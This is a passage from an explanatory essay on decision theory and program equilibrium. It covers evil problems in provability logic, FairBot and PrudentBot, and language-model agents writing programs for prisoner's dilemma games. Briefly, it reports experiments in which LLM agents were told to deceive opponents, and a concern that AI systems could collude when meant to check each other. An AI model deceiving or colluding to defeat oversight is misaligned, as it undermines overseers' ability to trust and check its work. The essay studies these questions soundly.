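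Someone who favors weighting problems can accept all this and still rank theories by their average results. The best theory would then depend on which problems are common. The theory with the highest average also may not be best in every problem, since it can lose in some if it gains more in others.

### Whether both agents face the same problem

Skalse discusses a more subtle reply, that XDT and YDT agents don't face the same problem even if they stand in front of the same boxes. He distinguishes three ways two agents' situations can be equivalent. The situations are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and options, with the same consequences. They are experientially equivalent if both agents observe the same things before choosing. They are epistemically equivalent if both assign the same probability to every proposition.

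In DP(XDT), the two agents' situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but they aren't epistemically equivalent if the agents know which theories they follow. In that case, an XDT agent treats its choice as evidence of what is in the opaque box, while a YDT agent doesn't. If two agents face the same problem only when their situations are epistemically equivalent, then YDT hasn't beaten XDT at the same problem, and the proof fails.

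Skalse thinks this reply may be satisfactory but points out that it also applies to Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent and an EDT agent who know their own theories are in different epistemic states too. Each can predict its own choice and infer whether box B is full. By the same standard, they face different problems, so the greater wealth of one-boxers is no evidence that one-boxing is better. The comparison would be valid only between agents who can't predict their own choices. This is a particular problem for defenders of LDT, whose main argument against CDT compares the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. They can't use the reply to defend LDT in DP(LDT) and still use that argument as before.

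### Choosing rightly and earning less

One can also accept that YDT agents earn more but deny that XDT agents make a mistake. Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box, so its followers get $1,000. If XDT had permitted the opaque box, that box would have been empty, and a follower who took it would have got nothing. So no other recommendation by XDT would have earned its followers more.

Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about dominance in Newcomb's problem. They compare holding the contents of the boxes fixed to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to the same sum. On their view, every method of constructing hypothetical situations has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test of decision theories. An FDT agent in DP(FDT) can therefore deny that it has left $2,000 behind, because the opaque box would have been empty if the agent's procedure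 had led it to choose that box.

But Yudkowsky and Soares also say they would rather compare theories by how much utility they tend to achieve in practice. In DP(FDT), the agent who takes the opaque box leaves with $2,000, and the FDT agent leaves with $1,000. A follower of FDT can explain why this isn't FDT's fault, but a causal decision theorist can give a similar explanation for why two-boxers leave with less.

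Another difficulty, according to Skalse, is that if XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, YDT presumably isn't wrong to recommend the opaque one, which holds $2,000. What is rational would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. The comparison with a winning lottery ticket is as weak here as it was for the $9 rock, because the agent in DP(XDT) has information that logically determines what the opaque box holds. Skalse suspects that anyone who tries to make sense of this will end up saying that the two agents face different problems.

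That may be too pessimistic. One of drnickbone's commenters distinguished winning as much as possible from winning the most of all possible agents. An XDT agent who takes the transparent box does the first but not the second. If we are asking which procedure to have, it is natural that a procedure's best result depends partly on how other people respond to it. DP(XDT) then shows that nobody can always win the most of all possible agents, but not that anybody fails to win as much as they can.

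### Refusing to lose money voluntarily

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) cite Skalse in a footnote and conclude that getting the highest possible payoff in every situation is "not a realistic desideratum" for a decision theory. They propose instead to count it against a theory if its followers lose money when they could have walked away without losing anything.

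Their main example is Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, so the expected gain from buying is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

A CDT agent buys a box anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of containing money. The agent therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. After buying it, the agent agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

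Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes this loss certain, in response to the possible objection that it depends on a disputed way of calculating expectations. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

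The seller would need to predict the buyer only slightly better than a coin toss if she put a little over $2 in the boxes instead of $3. Defenders of CDT who object that she can't predict them would therefore have to claim that she can't achieve even that accuracy. A buyer could escape the simplest version by tossing an unpredictable coin, but CDT never strictly prefers to toss it, and the seller could empty the boxes if she saw the buyer tossing it.

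Unlike DP(XDT), where the setter supplies all the prizes, these cases can make money for whoever sets them up, which matters outside philosophy. The seller in Adversarial Offer profits from trading with CDT agents, so she has a reason to look for them. An agent can avoid being exploited this way, for instance by refusing every offer, but it would then miss every good bargain. Avoiding exploitation is therefore only a minimum requirement, rather like a security level, and does not determine which of the many procedures that meet it is best.

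### Evil problems in provability logic

Skalse and drnickbone argue in words, and a sceptic could object that terms such as "decision theory" and "fair" are too vague for a proof. In November 2014, Fallenstein, co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, restated drnickbone's argument in provability logic. This logic is used to investigate what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*).

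Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Provability logic adds one symbol, a box, to ordinary logic, and □p means that PA proves p. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

The box makes some kinds of self-reference safe. No sentence can be true exactly when it is false, but there is a sentence that is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it, and it is equivalent to ¬□⊥. *A primer on provability logic* states the general rule. If p appears only inside boxes in a formula, then some sentence is equivalent to the formula with that sentence substituted for p. Such a sentence is called a fixed point of the formula. Any two fixed points of the same formula are provably equivalent, and a computer program can find one.

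Fallenstein represents an agent by a list of sentences, one for each possible action, exactly one of which is true. A second list represents the possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. A decision problem determines the outcome from the agent's action, and a decision theory determines the action from sentences about outcomes, which may appear only inside boxes. The agent can therefore prove things about its world but can't run it as a program. If it could, the agent inside that world would run the world again, and so on forever. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that every such theory takes exactly one action in every such problem.

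This allows a precise definition of fairness. Let a and b stand for two agents' actions, and P(a) and P(b) for the outcomes. A problem is extensional if

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

or, in words, if agents who take the same action always get the same outcome. It is provably extensional if provability logic proves this.

For any decision theory T of this kind, let B be the action that T takes in the following problem. An agent who takes B gets the second-best outcome, and an agent who takes any other action gets the best one. B is defined in terms of itself, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a B exists because T refers to outcomes only inside boxes. Once B is fixed, the outcome depends only on whether the agent's action is the same as B, so the problem is provably extensional. T takes B and gets the second-best outcome. Even an agent who can't reason and always takes the same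 action gets the best outcome if that action isn't B.

Fallenstein calls this T's "evil" problem. Every theory in the model has one, so none can be optimal in all provably fair problems. If extensionality is the right way to make fairness precise, considering only fair problems doesn't produce a theory that is best in all of them.

### What updateless decision theory can still achieve

The same model also yields a positive result about modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory. The agent starts with the best outcome and looks for an action such that PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds one, it takes that action. If not, it moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action. The agent is idealised, since it always knows when no proof exists.

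When modal UDT faces its own evil problem with two possible actions, PA can prove that the agent's action is the same as B, because B is defined as what modal UDT does there. The agent can therefore prove that it will get the second-best outcome whichever action it takes, and it takes the first action. An agent that took the second would have got the best outcome.

Suppose we add a true axiom stating what each action leads to in this problem. The new agent can prove that the second action brings the best outcome, so it takes that action and succeeds. This is possible because the evil problem still depends on what the old agent does without the axiom.

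Fallenstein proved that some true extra axiom works for every provably fair problem. Since the problem is fair, each action has a definite outcome, and the axiom can list them all. The agent can then prove what the best action leads to. It can't find a proof that some action leads to an even better outcome. If it did, it would take that action and, since its axioms are all true, get an outcome better than the best one available, which is impossible.

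The two results seem to conflict until one looks at the order of the quantifiers:

- For every decision theory, there is a provably fair problem in which it isn't optimal.
- For every provably fair problem, there is a true axiom with which modal UDT is optimal.

The second statement lets us choose the axiom after seeing the problem, so it doesn't give us one axiom that works for all problems, just as the fact that every number has a larger one doesn't give us a number larger than all the others. Modal UDT with any fixed axiom is a particular decision theory, and it has its own evil problem.

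The positive result is rather weak on its own, because the extra axiom is a list of correct answers, and a much simpler agent would also succeed with such a list. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens it. Suppose modal UDT's axioms are true and enable it to prove which action X, any rival theory in the model, takes in a provably fair problem and which outcome X gets. Then modal UDT does at least as well as X on that problem. Fairness lets it prove that it would get the same outcome by taking the same action, and its search will stop at that outcome unless it has already found a way to get a better one.

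A comment on that post replaces the special axiom for each problem with a stronger assumption about consistency. The weakest assumption in the series is ¬□⊥, that PA is consistent. The next is ¬□□⊥, that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and one can continue adding boxes. For any provably fair problem, every assumption from some point in the series onwards makes modal UDT optimal, but no single assumption in the series is strong enough for all such problems. This is still a much better result than one that depends on a list of answers, because the assumptions contain no information about the problem.

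A critic of the evil problems argued that the rival wins only because it may think for longer. In the ten-box problem, for example, the rival has to do all the TDT agent's thinking, and then a little more to use the result. An updateless agent could do just as well if somebody told it what the rival was going to do. On this view, the rival has more information but isn't any wiser, and a good theory should only have to match rivals whose behaviour it can work out. The improved result shows that modal UDT meets this standard in provably fair problems.

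The objection is persuasive when a rival calculates where the prize is, but it doesn't cover every case. An agent that always takes the opaque box wins DP(XDT) without thinking if XDT forbids that box, although it will do badly in many other problems. A CDT agent in drnickbone's first problem doesn't need to work out what the simulated agent did, because it would take both boxes whatever they contained. It earns more than the TDT agent because Omega didn't simulate it, not because it thinks more.

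The positive results also require the outcome to depend only on what the agent does. They can fail if the outcome depends on what someone can prove about the agent, as it often does when programs read each other's code.

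## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code

Two players play a single prisoner's dilemma, each submitting a computer program that chooses for them. Each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither side has an advantage in prediction, because each program can examine the other's whole decision procedure.

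Defecting still gives a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating against any fixed action by the opponent. But the players choose programs, and each program can respond to the other's code, so a player who submits a different program may face a different action.

### Programs that cooperate only with copies

In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz returned to the idea in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

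When two CliqueBots meet, they cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, Tennenholtz's term for a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, are also in program equilibrium.

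CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile. If somebody adds a comment to one copy, or rewrites it in another programming language, the two versions defect against each other even though they do the same thing. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it. A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the resulting action, but when two such programs meet, each runs the other forever.

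### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot instead cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, and it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of whom either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

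In fact the two FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In the notation of provability logic, where □p means that PA proves p, Löb's theorem states:

If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

The formula □p → p means "if PA proves p, then p is true". PA can prove this formula only for sentences it can prove anyway, though one might expect it to do so for every sentence. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA could prove the formula for the hypothesis, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

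The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence s that PA proves equivalent to □s → p. Suppose PA proves □p → p.

1. If PA proves s, it also proves □s → p, because the two are equivalent. It proves □s as well, because PA can check any proof that exists. So it proves p.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □s → □p.
3. Together with □p → p, this gives a proof of □s → p, which is equivalent to s. So PA proves s.
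4. PA therefore proves □s too, and from □s and □s → p it proves p.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code differs. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each statement separately, so both FairBots cooperate. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both FairBots cooperate.

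No program can score more than 2 against FairBot, since that would require defecting while FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. According to Barasz and colleagues, they can even use different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

The result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, which sounds more generous than FairBot. But the same argument, with defection in place of cooperation, shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers the open question of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. In the paper's proof system, the swap also turns every proof into a proof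 of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Even a CDT agent would be willing to submit FairBot, because its choice of program affects what the opponent's program does. The disagreement with CDT returns when FairBot is about to announce its choice. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms that print their answers at the same time. Neither answer affects the other, so by causal reasoning, a FairBot that switched to defection at the last moment would get 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that no program can ever get 3 from FairBot, because FairBot would have defected against any program that was going to switch.

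### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues don't see this as a virtue, though some readers may. Their deliberately silly example is someone with a cold, whose virus could mutate and make them much sicker but almost certainly won't. One can describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

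Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the added assumption that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires PA's consistency, which PA can't prove, so the second condition uses PA+1.

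The first condition makes PrudentBot as safe as FairBot. The second stops it from cooperating with CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot meet the second condition, and Löb's theorem then shows that they meet the first, much as it does for two FairBots. The table gives the row program's payoffs.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
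|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot is the only program with the highest payoff in every column, although at least one other program ties with it in each column. The test against DefectBot is essential because, as Barasz and colleagues prove, a program of this kind that considers only how its opponent treats it can't provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot.

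### Limited and unequal computing power

These programs search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch gives each program a limit on the length of the proofs it considers, plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. He then proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that any two programs will cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both limits are above some threshold.

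The limits don't have to be equal. A FairBot still gets 2 if it can search proofs a billion times longer than its opponent can, as long as the opponent's limit is above the threshold. Unusually, the extra computing power doesn't help it, because the weaker program cooperates only when it has a proof, and no amount of computing can produce a proof of something false. But if a program's limit is too low to find the proof it needs, it defects and both players get 1.

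Critch's result shows that bounded programs can cooperate in principle, but the proof searches may be impractical. Duclaux and colleagues describe the searches as finite but infeasible, so they proved theorems about what each program does and checked the proofs by computer, rather than running the programs.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a proof of this failure may be longer than the search limit. Whether such a proof can fit within roughly the same limit is an open problem in logic.

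### Why no program is best against all others

PrudentBot is uniformly best among the four programs in the table, but no program is uniformly best when the opponent can be any program. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X's exact code and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while other programs get 2 or more.

Such an opponent punishes a program for its code, so one might hope to exclude it as unfair. Barasz and colleagues consider a narrower class of programs, called modal agents, whose actions depend only on what can be proved about how the opponent acts toward them and toward certain simpler modal agents. The four programs in the table are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because modal agents can't distinguish two programs that provably always behave alike. Barasz and colleagues still find three obstacles to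 calling any modal agent optimal.

TrollBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot get 1 from TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 2. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. An agent can therefore do worse in one match because of the action that earned it a good score in another.

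Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice. But PrudentBot, which wasn't designed to make other programs fail, also chooses its move partly by how its opponent treats DefectBot. To get PrudentBot's cooperation, a program has to defect against DefectBot. TrollBot then defects against that program, which gets at most 1 from TrollBot, where CooperateBot gets 2. A program that doesn't get PrudentBot's cooperation gets at most 1 from PrudentBot, where FairBot gets 2. No program is therefore best against both TrollBot and PrudentBot.

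JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, whether or not the program cooperates with JustBot. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can therefore exploit JustBot by defecting while JustBot cooperates. But every modal agent acts the same way toward JustBot as toward FairBot, so none of them can exploit it. If we called a program optimal because it did well against all modal agents, we would have to rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, despite its obvious weakness.

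The remaining obstacle is that every modal agent has limited powers of prediction. It arises with a family of opponents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K, defined using the series of ever stronger consistency assumptions from the results on modal UDT. WaitFairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, which may use the K-th assumption, and if the next assumption in the series is true. The next assumption is true, so it never prevents WaitFairBot from cooperating, but nobody can prove that WaitFairBot cooperates without assuming at least that much. Barasz and colleagues state, with only an outline of the proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. CooperateBot reaches it for every K, but DefectBot can exploit CooperateBot.

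Barasz and colleagues compare their obstacles with earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992) about optimal play between Turing machines (a standard mathematical model of computers) that can read each other's code. Such results are to be expected. Suppose X is a program without access to random numbers that tries to match its opponent's choice in matching pennies. Let Y be a program that, against any opponent, works out what X would show against Y and shows the opposite side. If X gives an answer against Y, it loses, although a program that always showed the other side would beat Y. If X never gives an answer, it hasn't played optimally either. Y treats X much as the boxes in DP(XDT) treat followers of XDT.

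None of this rules out every useful sense of optimality, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a natural one exists for modal agents. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents we would expect it to meet, but they have no formal way to specify those opponents.

### Two problems that no modal agent can both solve

The optimality results for modal UDT don't carry over to program games, where the outcome also depends on what opponents can prove about the agent. Even with just two very simple problems of this kind, it can be impossible for a single agent to be optimal on both.

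In both problems, an agent either takes action a or doesn't, and the outcome is either good or bad. In the first, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a. In the second, it is good if and only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take a. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first problem, and one that never takes a succeeds in the second. But no modal agent gets the good outcome in both, even if it knows which one it faces. A modal agent here is one that uses facts about its problem only through what PA proves about them.

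To see why, let p be the statement that the agent takes a in the first problem, and q the statement that it takes a in the second.

1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement. Every claim of the form "PA proves this" would then be true, in both problems. The agent's choice depends only on such claims, so it would act the same way in both.
2. PA can follow this argument, so it proves that if PA is inconsistent, p and q are either both true or both false.
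3. Suppose the agent succeeds in both problems. Then PA proves p and also proves that q is false.
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do this only if it is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent can't succeed in both problems.

The agent might still take the right action in both problems. It fails because the good outcome requires a proof that it takes that action, and PA can't prove this.

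The same argument applies to the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. A second program could be written to cooperate if PA proves that its opponent defects. Some modal agents get a payoff of 2 from FairBot and others get 3 from the second program, but none gets both.

Neither problem singles out any agent or requires an opponent with unusual abilities. But the result doesn't extend to all programs. A program with a list of the two problems and the right action for each would succeed in both, since PA could check the list. That program isn't a modal agent, and it wouldn't recognise either problem under a different description.

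### Whether different safe programs cooperate

FairBot and PrudentBot show that mutual transparency can make cooperation safe. It is less obvious that two players who independently design safe programs will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares four designs and proves that they all cooperate with one another under mild conditions.

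Two of the designs are FairBot and a version of PrudentBot. A third cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. The fourth, ε-grounded FairBot, uses no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs simulate each other, the chain of simulations eventually ends because each one has a chance of cooperating outright. The last one cooperates, and the others copy it. DefectBot can sometimes exploit this program, getting 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, but its average of 1 + 2ε is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below ½.

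The main condition for cooperation is how strictly PrudentBot tests whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. If ε is 5%, ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot 95% of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires 90% cooperates with it, but one that requires 99% defects. CliqueBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with any of the other four designs. Oesterheld finds the results reassuring, which is right for players who use one of these designs, but players whose programs apply slightly different standards could still end up defecting even though they all wanted to cooperate.

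### Choosing among many equilibria

Program equilibrium doesn't determine how the players will share the gains from cooperation. Suppose Row's program defects 40% of the time and Column's always cooperates, but each program always defects if the other player submits a different program. Row expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and Column expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Either player would get at most 1 by switching programs, so this is an equilibrium too. Column would prefer the equilibrium in which each player gets 2, but transparency alone gives Row no reason to agree to it. Barasz and colleagues note that in other games, too, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original problem into a coordination or bargaining problem but don't provide a way to solve it.

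Duclaux and colleagues studied the equilibria among eight programs, including FairBot with a proof limit. They used payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects. They found 21 basic equilibria (from which one can construct the rest) in three groups. In one group everyone always cooperates, and in another everyone defects. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18 and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player uses it at least a ninth of the time in all of them.

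They also simulated populations in which more successful programs become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5% did. These figures assume one answer to the open problem about proof lengths, which affects some of the outcomes. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the eight-program populations reached full cooperation. This suggests mutual defection may be a smaller danger than the number of equilibria implies, at least in mixtures like these. But the simulations can't show what would happen in a population with many programs like TrollBot or with programs that demand more than an equal share.

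### When the code is only partly visible

Real opponents rarely see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program only a probability for each program it might be facing. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees, pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A player who shows a cooperative test version and runs a different program gains nothing from transparency, because the opponent has no reason to trust the test version.

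With partial information, the eight programs cooperated only when their confidence in the opponent reached a set level. For programs that required 80% confidence, all equilibria led to mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. The threshold is probably sharp partly because the set of programs was small and their confidence levels were fixed. Duclaux and colleagues do not necessarily regard cooperation as good here, because they worry about AI systems colluding when they are supposed to check each other.

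*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with numbers that players adjust gradually. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number and with γ times the opponent's number. With the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, and the opponent's cooperation raises it by 2. Near the midpoint, where both cooperate half the time, a small increase in a player's number raises the opponent's probability of cooperating γ times as much as the player's own. The increase therefore raises the player's payoff if γ is above ½. Below that value, selfish learning moves towards defection.

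Todorov and colleagues confirmed the threshold in simulations. They also used neural networks whose responsiveness to each other could change through learning. Networks that started well above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that started with no responsiveness didn't reliably do so. In the simpler model, γ is part of the rules, so a player can't submit something that ignores its opponent. The model therefore explains how selfish players might learn to cooperate once they respond to each other strongly enough, but not why they would choose to respond.

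### Programs written by language models

Language models can read and write code without searching for formal proofs, which makes program games much easier to play in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict a program's behavior, asking whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84.2% with all names replaced by meaningless strings. Newer models may do better, but this kind of accuracy isn't a substitute for FairBot's guarantee. An opponent in a program game might try to fool a reader, which the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to do.

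In a second experiment, agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players on a grid can take each other's coins. Each pair played ten times, and the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated the experiment ten times.

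The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more but didn't do much better than them. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model a population, the pure payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and one of deceptive agents were both stable, so even here the result depended on the population's initial makeup.

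It is hard to say how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first match, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents moved towards simple strategies that respond to the opponent's earlier moves. Such strategies can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when players can't see each other's code. A test of the one-shot game would separate the two explanations.

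In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program as a best response to the opponent's current code. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players in those tasks gain by working together, so these results are weak evidence that such a program would be safe against an opponent that tried to exploit it. A program that always best-responds to the code it reads would swerve in Chicken against any opponent whose code always goes straight.

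## A predictor that the agent can simulate

Reading an opponent's code can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. In the usual story, the predictor models the agent, and the agent knows little about her. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate her whole calculation before choosing. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed this version in April 2010, distilling it from prisoner's dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. A member of a decision theory mailing list later published it on LessWrong with his permission.

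### How the stronger agent loses

Box A holds $1,000 as before, and box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor concluded that the agent would take only B. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so she relies on general facts about it, such as which decision theory it follows and how much it can compute. Suppose the agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT).

1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether B is full.
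2. It treats the contents as settled. Taking both boxes then brings $1,000 more whether B is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but she knows that it will simulate her and then take both boxes whatever it finds. She leaves B empty.

The agent's simulation correctly shows that box B is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with the same theory but too little computing power to finish the simulation remains uncertain about B, so it reasons as it would in the ordinary problem and takes only B. If the predictor can follow that reasoning, the agent gets $1,000,000.

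Nothing in the story is impossible, and the predictor's prediction is right, although some readers thought the story contradicted itself because the predictor responds to the agent's choice while the agent assumes that she doesn't. Step 2 is strange because an agent whose theory was meant to solve Newcomb's problem reasons like a CDT agent. An LDT agent normally takes one box because it asks what the prediction would be if its procedure had a different output. But once it has calculated the prediction, it remains certain of it even when it supposes a different output.

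UDT avoids a similar trap when box B is transparent, because the agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw the money. When the agent simulates the predictor, however, it deduces the contents of B from facts it had at the start, and UDT as usually defined has it disregard new observations but not new deductions.

Dai sees the problem as a simplified picture of bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the $10 game in which a human plays a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human remembers only that UDT is a powerful predictor, so he writes down 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write down 1, which it does. (They credit the game to a 2011 work by Vladimir Slepnev, but Dai couldn't find it there and believes he was the first to think of it.) Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. Unlike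 the $9 rock, this human would have asked for less if UDT agents had a reputation for refusing. The human's demand depends on the agent's procedure through the crude generalisation that strong predictors give way, which anyone can apply without computing anything.

### Deciding before looking

Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using a small fraction of its computing power, instead of simulating the predictor. If the predictor can follow the first million steps of the agent's reasoning, and the agent decides within those steps to take only one box, she can foresee the decision and fill B.

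The agent has to know early on when to stop thinking, which is difficult. In Newcomb's problem, it might soon work out that finishing the simulation would cost it $999,000. In an unfamiliar problem, it can't tell without some investigation whether it would gain more from being predictable or well informed. Abram Demski, who has studied agents that fix a policy after limited thought, describes a trade-off between stopping too early, when the agent's beliefs are still poor, and stopping too late, when it is no longer deciding ahead of the predictor. He suggests that an agent could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, where it might notice that deciding early gets better results. If it noticed this too late, it could do no better than take both boxes.

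Experience can replace some of this foresight. Suppose the agent meets the predictor repeatedly, and she expects it to do whatever it did last time. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, so taking one is better for any agent that values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. An agent can also learn the benefit of being quick to simulate, if the predictor rewards cooperation that she can foresee and assumes that any agent whose program takes too long to run won't cooperate. But experience can't help an agent that meets the predictor only once. And if the predictor looks only at the agent's code and ignores its past choices, the agent will learn by trial and error to take both boxes.

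### Ignoring what one has calculated

Another remedy is for the agent to be updateless about logical facts as well as observations. It chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before it ran the simulation, when it didn't yet know what the predictor would calculate. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an early statement of UDT, allows this. Its agent uses a "mathematical intuition" to estimate how various programs would run, given each output it might produce.

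Suppose the agent initially thinks the prediction will match its choice with probability 0.99. Taking one box then has the higher expected payoff, as in the ordinary problem, so the agent commits to taking one box whatever it later calculates. If the predictor knows this, she fills B. The agent can then simulate her as thoroughly as it likes, which is an advantage over deciding early.

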